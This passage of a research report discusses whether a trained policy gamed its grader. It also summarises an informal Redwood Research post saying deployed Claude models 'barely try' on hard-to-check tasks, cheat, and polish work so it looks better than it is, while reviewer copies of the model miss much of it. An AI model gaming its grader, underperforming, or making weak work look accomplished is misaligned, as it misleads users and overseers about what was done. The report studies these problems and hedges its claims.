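| Late originals, but neither plain version | Readers like the new style, and the reasoning stayed the same |
| Early arguments, in both versions | The grader rewarded worse arguments |
| Early plain versions, but late originals | The new style hides weaker reasoning from people too |

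Interpreting the third row as gaming also requires knowing that the training grader preferred the late arguments to the early ones. The grader never compared the two, so the researchers would have to run that comparison as well, preferably with the grader's original parameters.

### Informal reports about deployed models

The policy in this study is small and was trained for only 48 steps. There are informal reports about larger models in everyday use. One of them, Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, draws on a safety researcher's work, mostly with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which newer models have since replaced. In the researcher's experience, the models "barely try" on conceptual and writing tasks that are very hard to check. The researcher also thinks that models are improving faster at making their work look good than at doing it.

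According to the post, when a second copy of the model reviewed the work, its ratings could correlate poorly with real progress, partly because runs with cheating accomplished less but looked better. Reviewers caught more cheating when they were told which kind to look for.

These are one person's impressions, with no blind comparison and no count of how often the problems occurred. The author warns that the tasks were unusually hard and that some failures may reflect a lack of ability. The author attributes the behavior mainly to poor rewards on tasks that are hard to grade, but this is a guess, because the author couldn't observe the training. The symptoms also differ, since the author complains of sloppy work and skipped steps, while De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues' policy wrote longer and firmer answers.

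Still, according to both accounts, a model's writing can look more accomplished without the thinking behind it getting better. The author gave a 70% chance that the specific problems in the post would be greatly reduced within a year. But the author considered it very likely that similar ones would persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking the work is not much easier than doing it, and moral argument is a task of that kind.
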